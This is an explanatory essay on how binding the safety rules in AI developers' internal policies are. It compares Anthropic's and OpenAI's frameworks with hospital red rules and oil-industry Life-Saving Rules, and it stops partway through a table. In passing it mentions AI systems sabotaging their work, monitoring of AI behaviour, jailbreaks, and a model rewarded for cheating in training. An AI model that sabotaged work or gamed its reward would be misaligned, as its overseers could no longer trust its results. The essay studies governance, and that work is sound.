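# Mandatory safety rules and discretionary guidance in AI developers' internal policies

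## What makes a safety rule mandatory

AI developers write internal safety policies, which contain rules and advice for staff about what has to happen before the company trains a new model, uses it internally or releases it to customers. A mandatory rule is a safety requirement that staff may not skip on their own judgement; any exception needs permission from a named authority other than the people who want it. Advisory guidance is recommended practice, and staff may depart from it when they judge that right. A skipped step is a safety action that a mandatory rule or advisory guidance called for and that staff did late, only in part or not at all.

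### What the policies cover

The policies cover most of a model's lifecycle. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into computer systems or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. They build safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers. They protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. They maintain the training environments, which are the simulated tasks and computers used to train the model. Finally, someone decides whether to release it.

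The best-known of these policies is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on catastrophic risk. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for release and eleven describe security for model weights, but only eight set out conditions for halting development. None of the survey's nine headings is about training environments, and a developer's rules on those may be in unpublished documents.

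Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide.

A threshold is the first half of an if-then commitment, which is a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a stated capability appears. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example in which the threshold, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store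 it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Because the tests are approximate, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once results show that the model is near the tripwire. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in 2025, when several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold and applied heavier safeguards as a precaution.

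### Why "must" does not settle the matter

Writers of internet technical standards have long used a convention to separate requirements from advice. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119, sets it down (RFC stands for Request for Comments, the series in which the standards appear). MUST marks an absolute requirement. MAY marks a truly optional item, which one vendor can include and another can leave out. SHOULD lies in between, since there may be valid reasons to ignore it in particular circumstances, but "the full implications must be understood and carefully weighed before choosing a different course".

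That condition is stricter than ordinary office usage, where "should" often means little more than "it would be nice". A SHOULD is still advisory, because the person departing from it decides alone whether the reasons are good enough. Bradner does not require that person to record the reasons or report them to anyone. He allows authors to use MUST only where programs need it to work together, or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. They may not use it to impose a favourite method.

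An AI developer could reasonably borrow this vocabulary, but a company's internal rules lack a form of enforcement that internet standards have. A program that ignores a MUST will often fail to exchange data with other programs, so its makers find out. A team that skips a test for dangerous capabilities still gets a working product, probably sooner.

Bradner also notes that the force of the words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in. A "must" in a voluntary policy, which the company can rewrite, is weaker than a "must" in a statute. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, narrows that gap by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But companies choose what to write in those frameworks, and one that writes "we may pause" complies whether or not it pauses.

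A safety rule's force depends on more than its verb. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and ranked their verbs by strength. "Must", "will", "commit to" and plain statements of present practice rank highest, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". How a commitment binds can also change when a developer revises its scope, its trigger, who acts, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu concludes that counting verb changes alone would have missed most of the changes that mattered.

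In Google DeepMind's framework, for example, a promise that safety cases (structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe) "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary". The framework also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and its threshold for models that speed up AI research no longer gives a doubling in pace as an illustration. A search for weaker verbs would find only the first of these changes. Language models did much of the coding in Zhu's study and no second person coded independently, so readers should treat its proportions with some caution. The examples are easier to trust because anyone can check them against the published texts.

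### Six things to look for

A weak verb can make the rest of a safety rule irrelevant, so the verb is the first thing to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes a commitment by the developer xAI that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Because of the word "may", xAI could leave the system running in any circumstances without breaking this commitment.

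The next element is the trigger, the event that brings the rule into force. Two people who disagree about a release would still read a good trigger the same way. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, had triggers of this sort for a full assessment: a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) since the last model assessed, or six months of accumulated improvements. Most developers are vaguer. Eight of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored got 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and their policies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" instead.

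A rule also needs an owner who must act and is held responsible if nothing happens. The rule can identify the owner by job title, but assigning the duty to "the company" isn't enough, because each team can assume that another team is handling it.

Some mandatory rules allow waivers, which are recorded permissions from a named authority to depart from the rule. A waiver procedure gives people under pressure an alternative to evading the rule, and it takes the decision away from the team that wants to ship. Waivers can also become a weakness, and much depends on who may grant them. An executive who is also responsible for the launch date will find it hard to refuse.

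Stop authority is the right of workers of any rank to halt work when a mandatory rule is not met. It is separate from the power to approve work. Hospitals have "red rules", a few rules whose breach stops work immediately, and the oil and gas industry has a similar short list called Life-Saving Rules. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to a designated officer, and OpenAI's staff may raise concerns about violations. These rights are weaker than stop authority because neither, by itself, delays a release while someone investigates the complaint.

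Finally, a developer must at least record each breach of a mandatory rule, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a test was skipped or finished. Ideally, a breach also has a consequence that staff could have predicted. Records that only the company sees are of limited use to anyone else. Bengio and colleagues report that there are still few outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

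Real rules usually have some of these six features and lack others, so the line between mandatory and advisory is less clear in practice than in the definition. The waiver deserves the closest look, because a rule is only advice if a team can excuse itself from it, even when it is worded as a requirement.

### One rule written four ways

A team might be told to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release when it has already promised a launch on Friday. The full tests take two weeks, and a retrained version of the model arrived on Monday. The team is not reckless, and it has some reason to believe that the new version is much like the old one, which passed. This situation is plausible. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives developers strong incentives to comply only superficially.

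Suppose a policy includes the advice "Teams should test each model for dangerous capabilities before release." A team decides that its old results are close enough and releases a new model without testing it. If the team takes "should" in Bradner's sense, it first thinks carefully about what could go wrong, but nobody outside the team learns whether it did. The team has broken no rule, and an investigator six months later would find no record of the decision to examine.

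The rule "Each model must be tested for dangerous capabilities before release" makes testing mandatory but doesn't say who must do it. The product team can assume that the evaluation team has done it, while the evaluation team thinks its work is finished because it tested the earlier version. Or the product team can choose its own test, such as a set of biology questions that takes an afternoon. Simple tests of that kind were the most common in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment essay, which also describes laboratory studies in which novices attempt real tasks with the model's help.

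The team could also test the model with its refusals switched on and record a pass when it declines every question. Serious testers remove the refusals first, because a clever user may get past them later. Or the team could call Friday's launch a "preview" and argue that it isn't a release. In each case, the team could claim, more or less honestly, that it followed the rule.

A safety rule can be written as a requirement with a waiver procedure: "The head of evaluations must complete the full test suite on the final version of every model, and sign the results, before anyone outside the company can use it. Only the chief safety officer may waive this, in writing, with reasons and an expiry date. The board receives every waiver. Any employee may halt a release that has neither a signature nor a waiver." This wording closes the gaps about previews, old versions and improvised tests. The team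 can still ask for a waiver on Thursday night, when refusing is hardest, and cite the last three waivers as precedent.

If the officer always agrees, everyday practice will gradually drift from the written rule. Even so, the team's position has changed considerably, because a named person outside the team has made the decision and the reasons are in writing. Launching without asking would clearly breach the rule, and a junior engineer would have the right to stop the launch.

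A **hard stop** is a technical control that prevents work from continuing until a condition is met. Here, the company's release system blocks a model from its public servers until it finds a signed test result for that exact version. A team can't skip this step by forgetting it, and it can't persuade the software to make an exception. A hurried team could still try to get around the control in other ways. It can upload a thin report, since software can check that a file exists and has the right signature but has a harder time assessing whether the testers made a real effort. It can ask the engineers who run the release system for an emergency override, which gives those engineers the power to waive the rule, perhaps without anyone having decided that they should have it. Or it can serve the model from machines that the control doesn't cover.

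The hard stop and the waiver procedure work well together, as the override shows. A hard stop that allowed no exceptions would also delay urgent repairs to a model already in use, and someone would eventually build an unauthorized way around it.

None of the four wordings requires the company to act on a bad result. A team could finish every test, find that the model gives expert help with nerve agents, file the report and still launch as planned. The testing rule also needs an if-then commitment, and that commitment needs the same inspection for verb, trigger, owner, waiver, stop authority and consequence.

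There are four main views on how firm such rules should be. Some people want a list of absolute rules, short enough for every employee to memorise, with no procedure for exceptions. Others would leave more to the judgement of staff and executives, provided they publish their reasons when they depart from recommended practice. A third group, which distrusts both memory and good intentions, would build the important rules into technical systems that block work until someone has met the required conditions. A fourth doubts that a company can hold itself to its own rules under commercial pressure, and wants regulators, auditors or courts to enforce them.

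## Where AI developers' policies now draw the line

Readers of a safety framework usually have to work out for themselves which sentences bind the company. Anthropic made this easier in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). It also put many of its plans for future safeguards into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, as nonbinding public goals. Its main reason for these changes was that one company cannot make AI safe by restraining only itself.

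Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same structure.

### What Anthropic commits itself to

Anthropic's firmest commitments are about procedure and disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must describe the threats Anthropic considered, its test results, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed.

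Anyone can check whether a Risk Report is late. The trigger for a "significantly" more capable model leaves Anthropic much more discretion, because only the company can decide whether a model meets that description.

Anthropic's policy contains less about the safeguards themselves. The company will keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it activated in May 2025. These are mainly meant to stop people with basic scientific training from getting serious help with chemical or biological weapons. They include controls against theft of the model's weights and classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic may replace one measure with another as long as the overall protection does not get weaker.

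Anthropic makes a looser promise about the other safeguards described in its Risk Reports. It will either keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore drop a safeguard without breaking the policy if it reports the change afterwards, generally in the next Risk Report, perhaps six months later. This promise is firmer than Bradner's SHOULD because it requires a report, but weaker than a mandatory rule because nobody has to approve the change first.

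Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must approve each Risk Report and decide whether the company's development and release plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models create anyway. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means and receives complaints that the company has broken it, which gives one employee a lot of responsibility.

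### Goals and recommendations

Goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap are less binding than the commitments, though some are more precise. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of getting better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. To meet the goal, its internal method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. The goal had a deadline of 1 January 2027, a way of measuring success and a stated level of confidence ("moderate").

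Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties the company had run between April and September. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. If it had failed, it would have had to say so in a Risk Report, but it could then have set an easier goal. It promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it.

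The main table in Anthropic's policy can make two goals seem more binding than they are. It uses "We will" to introduce both the jailbreak goal and a plan to log all critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. On Zhu's ranking of verbs, that wording would signal the strongest kind of commitment. According to a footnote, however, this part of the table only summarises promises made elsewhere. Both promises were among the Roadmap's goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

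Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are the most demanding and least binding part of its policy. It words them with "should" and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They refer to SL4, the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The table below compares the recommendations with Anthropic's plans for itself.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
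|---|---|---|
| Models help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near SL4 |
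| AI systems with important work sabotage it | Describe capabilities, monitoring and overall risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Models automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Do ambitious security research, keep full logs, test alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

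### What moved when Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated Anthropic's own duties from its recommendations for the industry. The full standard of safety is now a recommendation, and Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it meets that standard and, if it doesn't, why it is going ahead.

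Rules about models that might pursue harmful goals of their own illustrate the difference. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), two weeks before the rewrite the company had to write an affirmative case once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The case had to identify the most pressing risks of this kind and explain how the company had dealt with them. Under version 3.4, a strong argument against sabotage is something that "a frontier developer should make". Anthropic expects to be able to make this argument too, but commits only to describing the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

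Anthropic also stopped writing lists of controls for future, more dangerous models. It called such lists "overly rigid" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. An argument can take account of safeguards invented after a list was written, but it is harder to check because someone has to judge whether it is good enough.

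Anthropic's requirement for outside review has become firmer. The company must now get a review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that a report leaves out too much. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sees the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks it to publish its findings, including any disagreement. The review is mandatory, but Anthropic does not have to act on the reviewer's criticism.

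### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April, made it explicit that Anthropic may choose to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules on reports about individual models.

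It's hard to tell whether the new weapons threshold is stricter. The threshold in version 3.1 covered models that could significantly help, for instance, a team of experts with moderate resources to make weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. By version 3.4, damage on the scale of Covid-19 was enough, which should bring in more models. But the model also had to be able to do the work of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which may exclude some models that would have met the old threshold.

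The text also changed in smaller ways. Under version 3.1, all staff with regular security clearance would see complete Risk Reports. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest, but it now has to disclose every redaction in the public version.

The threshold for automated AI research became harder to reach. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in methods, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

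In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI. By version 3.4, the pace also had to be double the fastest the company had sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Further acceleration had to be likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives METR's estimate from the private figures as 1.97, and adds that most of the relevant researchers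 at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had now met the threshold. According to Zinner, whose newsletter quotes the filing, Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In a safety report dated 9 November, Anthropic said it believed its newest model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

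Anthropic's current obligations are unclear. Version 2.2 required a set of safeguards once a threshold was crossed, but under version 3.4 much of the planned response consists of Roadmap goals that Anthropic had already started working on. The duty to get an outside review depends on a model having crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that meets it. The company wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

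### Reporting a violation and asking about one

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected violation of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, as well as a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, keep a record and protect the person who complained from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly summary that includes complaints Anthropic could not substantiate. It is also told promptly about any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional.

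Anthropic updated its internal policy on reporting violations in February 2026 and published the update in March. Employees can now also ask informally about a possible violation. This helps an engineer who wants to find out whether a step is mandatory without accusing a colleague. Staff still don't have the authority to stop work.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 bases its main requirements on two levels of capability, High and Critical. It covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could create new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

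The level determines when the safeguards have to be ready. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. The framework thus treats a model as dangerous even if no customer uses it, since thieves could steal it or staff could lose control of it.

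These are requirements that apply at a definite point, but the word "sufficiently" leaves a large decision to the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision unless the board reverses it, an arrangement similar to Anthropic's.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. On 28 September it issued guidelines on safety cases for training, which extend these structured safety arguments to a stage before release.

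### What developers promise about stopping

Developers differ widely in how they word promises to stop work. Meta's framework of February 2025 has one of the plainest versions, under which Meta must stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it lists and Meta can't reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, left the company an alternative. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. xAI made a weaker commitment, saying only that it "may" shut a system down.

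Meta's wording leaves room for judgement, since someone has to conclude that the model "uniquely" enables the harm and that nothing will reduce it. An outsider who learned of that conclusion could still check whether Meta had kept its word, but no such check is possible for xAI.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain situations, which depend partly on its competitors. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. It did postpone a model in November 2026. According to HuffPost Greece's news report *Anthropic*, the company moved the start of pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, from November to January so that it had time to protect its weights better and raise its alignment standards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted, and said that it could last longer.

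The postponement was voluntary, and Anthropic could decide differently next time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, described the company's recent actions as first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". One of them may already be close to a rule. *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a short Russian news item from the-geek.ru, describes an experimental ban on using a new frontier model for research into more powerful models during the first 14 days after its training. Such a ban would have a clear trigger, a fixed length and an exception for safety research, but the news item is weak evidence for these details.

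### Two ways to measure how binding a text is

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other hazardous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

The companies' scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear capability threshold for pausing development. Discretionary wording, such as xAI's "may", made the problem worse.

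This method makes it easy to compare companies and gives each a list of things to fix. The percentages look more exact than they are, because they depend on which criteria the researchers chose, how they weighted them and how generously they scored. A long, detailed framework also has more chances to earn points than a short one with a single firm rule. The scores go out of date quickly, too. The assessment came out in 2025, before Anthropic moved its general standard of acceptable risk into its recommendations for the industry.

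Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which is about what an object or text makes possible for its users, to ask which actions the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. A request, unlike a demand, can be declined. To see which dangers the framework covers, they compared it with a large catalogue of AI risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

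"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" reports that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of catalogued AI risks. On the paper's reading, the framework encourages the company to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. OpenAI writes in the framework that models with "High" capabilities must have safeguards, but this requirement doesn't guarantee mitigation if the people bound by it also decide when they have met it.

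This kind of analysis is good at finding permissions that a search for "must" and "should" would miss. It would probably also catch the "We will" in Anthropic's table that refers back to a nonbinding goal. But another careful reader might classify the same sentence differently, particularly where one passage sets a requirement and a later one lets executives interpret it. Comparing OpenAI's document with a general catalogue of risks is also a little unfair, because the document is about catastrophic harm and a company can deal with other harms in other policies. A text that allows the chief executive to release a dangerous model is weak evidence of how likely he is to do it.

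Both methods measure only the wording of a company's policy, and its conduct can be worse or better than that. In 2024, Anthropic's policy required a round of safety tests every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. In 2026, it delayed training its next model without citing any rule that required the delay. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

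## The case for a short list of rules without exceptions

Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirements use words such as "sufficiently" and "significantly", which leave each company to judge whether it has met them. Supporters of absolute rules want to remove that judgement for the few actions that matter most. A developer would choose perhaps five or ten, word them so that anyone can see whether staff have done them, and stop work whenever they haven't. Ordinary procedures would cover everything else.

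### Deciding before the deadline

The simplest argument for a short list is that people can remember it. An engineer who starts a training run late in the evening won't reread a long safety framework first. The oil and gas industry had a similar problem. Contractors make up over 80% of its workforce, according to its international association, IOGP (2018), and they had to learn different requirements for each client even though the work and its dangers were much the same.

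A rule written in advance also spares people from making a hard decision when they are least fit to make it. The team with a launch on Friday had a strong incentive to decide that its old results were close enough. It might have decided otherwise six months earlier, when no launch was at stake.

Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, describes how NASA prepared for decisions of this kind. Before each Apollo flight, managers, astronauts, flight controllers and contractors agreed on rules for what to do about possible failures and who had the authority to do it. They rehearsed the rules in simulations for about 90 days before launch and rewrote any that didn't work. Some rules set "go/no-go" points, at which controllers had to decide whether to commit the crew to the next phase of the mission.

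One of the Apollo 11 rules covered the loss of telemetry, the instrument readings that the lunar module sent to Earth. It settled a disagreement before the flight that would have been bad to have during the descent. Planners had found that for some landing sites they would lose telemetry between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The crew thought voice contact would be enough there, while the flight controllers wanted telemetry throughout. After simulations, they agreed that controllers could manage without constant data but needed enough for each go/no-go decision. Under the final rule, the crew had to abort if they lost all telemetry early in the powered descent, but had to carry on and land if they lost it after a late point called "low gate".

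NASA had written down responses to about 80% of the problems that came up during Apollo flights. That figure shows how much an organisation can foresee, but not how much safer this made the crews. Keyser adds that staff "readily" solved the other 20% by reasoning in the same way, though they had little or no time to check their answers. The mission rules were long and detailed, so they are better evidence for deciding on responses in advance than for keeping a list of rules short.

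People outside the company also benefit when it decides in advance. If a developer promises never to release a model before completing a named set of tests, a customer or rival only needs to know whether the tests were completed before release to tell whether it kept its word. To judge a promise of "sufficient" safeguards, they have to reconstruct the developer's reasoning and then decide whether they agree. Even the simpler promise can't be checked unless outsiders can find out whether the tests were completed in time.

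### Red rules and the right to stop

A clear rule can also allow junior staff to object. Bader's *Red Rules for Boards* gives an example, which he credits to an American government health agency, that no hospital patient may have a test, medicine, blood product or procedure without wearing an identification bracelet. A junior nurse can enforce this by checking the patient's wrist, without having to question the surgeon's plan.

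In a qualitative study of Romanian hospitals, *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, staff described relying on stop rules that could interrupt work "without requiring a prolonged argument". In one case, laboratory staff noticed that the label on a specimen didn't match the register, and the hospital withdrew the samples before anyone analysed them. The rules varied between departments, so the study mostly supports having a recognised reason to stop, whether or not it is on a formal list.

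Hospitals took the idea of red rules from industries such as manufacturing, and some applied it badly. *Some red rules shouldn't rule in hospitals* (2008), an article from the American nonprofit Institute for Safe Medication Practices, sets out criteria for choosing red rules. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, hosts the full text online.

Red rules should be few, well understood and memorable, and hospitals should reserve them for steps whose omission can cause serious harm. Each rule must be one that everyone can and should follow every time, so it cannot contain wording such as "except when". Anyone who notices a breach has the authority and the duty to stop the work. Managers at every level, including the board, must support every stoppage whatever it costs, and then deal with the cause of the breach. Whoever broke the rule gets a chance to explain, and their rank must not affect the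 judgement.

ISMP's good examples include the count of sponges and instruments before a surgeon closes an incision. If the surgeon starts to close before the counts match, everyone in the room is responsible for stopping the operation. Before adopting this rule, the hospital's leaders need the surgeons to agree that closing with a wrong count is more dangerous than leaving the incision open while staff look for the missing sponge.

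ISMP lists scanning the bar code on every medicine among the misuses of red rules, even though it looks like an equally good candidate. Scanners break down, some products don't scan properly, and emergencies can leave no time to scan. A hospital could make scanning a red rule only after fixing its systems so that missed scans were very rare. Otherwise staff would learn that they can break a red rule several times a day without consequences.

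ISMP's definition of a red rule allows departures in "rare or urgent situations", but its criteria forbid writing exceptions into the rule. The two are compatible if an emergency can excuse someone who broke the rule but nobody can count on being excused in advance.

Oil and gas companies give workers a broader authority to stop work. IOGP wants anyone with any doubt about a job's safety to be able to halt it without repercussions, so this authority doesn't depend on having a list of absolute rules. But a junior worker who has only a doubt may have to argue with a senior colleague who doesn't share it, and a missing bracelet or signature is much easier to point to.

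Management's support for a rule matters more than the rule's wording. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who advises hospitals on safety, said in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) that if a hospital calls a breach unacceptable and then does nothing, employees "will call their bluff". Staff at an AI developer would see whether management supported a rule the first time an engineer followed it and delayed a launch that the chief executive had already announced.

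Breaking a red rule automatically stops the work, but it doesn't automatically lead to punishment. Marx distinguishes honest error, risky shortcuts and recklessness, and thinks only recklessness deserves punishment. An IOGP member company reviewed 353 incidents it had marked as possible staff violations. In 90% of them, it found causes in the system, such as unclear procedures, too few resources or confusing labels. A company that punished every breach would often punish the wrong person and lead other staff to hide their breaches.

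### How the oil and gas industry chose its rules

IOGP based its first Life-Saving Rules on reports of 1,484 fatal incidents between 1991 and 2010 and 1,173 "high potential events", roughly near misses that could have killed someone. It published the 18 rules in 2010. IOGP estimated that following them could have prevented around 70% of the deaths.

For its 2018 revision, the association reviewed its records again, this time covering 2008 to 2017, when its members reported 710 deaths. Because the rules are about actions that an individual worker controls, IOGP excluded plane crashes, violent attacks and "process safety" events, such as major leaks and explosions. It also excluded incidents with too little information. That left 405 deaths, and the reviewers looked for a smaller set of rules that would have prevented as many of them as possible. Their nine rules addressed 330 of the deaths,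 or 81%.

A later check showed that the nine rules also addressed 46 of the process safety deaths, bringing the total to 376, or about 53% of all 710 deaths. The 81% therefore depends heavily on which deaths IOGP left out. Both percentages also hold only if everyone would have followed the rules, and neither measures what happened after companies adopted them.

IOGP shortened the list mainly to get more companies to use the same one. *Data driven update to industry Life-Saving Rules* (Carvalho, Walker and colleagues, 2020), written by people who worked on the rules, says the revision made the list simpler while keeping its ability to prevent deaths. IOGP asks companies to adopt all nine rules as written and to manage other deadly risks through training, campaigns and their existing systems rather than add a tenth rule.

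Shell had used 12 rules of its own since 2009. According to JPT's *Transition to Industry Life-Saving Rules Embeds Human Performance in Practice*, it switched to the industry's nine rules partly because major suppliers wanted a common standard. Shell also wanted the new "Line of Fire" rule, which tells workers to stay out of the way of vehicles, falling objects and anything under pressure.

That rule covers 135 of the 330 deaths, far more than any other, but it is also one of the hardest to check. Two people can easily disagree about whether a colleague was standing in a safe place. It is much easier to see whether someone has locked and tagged a power supply before starting a repair. IOGP evidently thought it was better to include a vague rule about the most common cause of death than to have a list that anyone could check completely.

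The Campbell Institute (2017), an American centre for workplace safety, also suggests judging candidate rules by whether workers recognise them as important enough that they would not want to work next to somebody who breaks them. Such rules can address very severe dangers, or lesser ones that are very common.

The dangers that IOGP set aside are the ones most like those in a safety framework. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would probably resemble an explosion at a plant more than a fall from a ladder, because it would result from many people's decisions about design, testing and maintenance. *Golden Rules to Improve Process Safety Behaviour*, a consultancy's page on similar lists, criticizes most of the oil industry's lists for covering hazards such as lifting and electrical work without explicitly addressing major accidents.

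Australia's oil and gas association, APPEA, tried to fill the gap by writing separate rules. Its *Process Safety Guide* (2016) arranges them by project stage, from exploration and design to shutting a site down. AI developers could do the same for training, internal use and release, but a list for each stage would soon stop being short.

### An illustration for an AI developer

An imaginary AI developer could apply the same method, starting with near misses because it has no archive of fatal accidents. In its incident log, one team released a retrained model relying on the previous version's tests. Engineers ran a hacking test on machines that they wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. Someone copied a model's weights to an unapproved server to finish a job faster. Someone else left the classifiers switched off in a public service after a debugging session. Reviewers missed a flaw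 in a training environment that rewarded the model for cheating. A round of regular tests finished three days late, as one did at Anthropic in 2024.

The developer turns these incidents into possible rules, adds two more from its existing policy, and asks two questions about each.

| Possible rule | Could skipping it cause severe harm? | Can anyone check it, yes or no? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
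| The head of evaluations has signed test results for this exact version before outsiders can use it | Yes | Yes | Keep |
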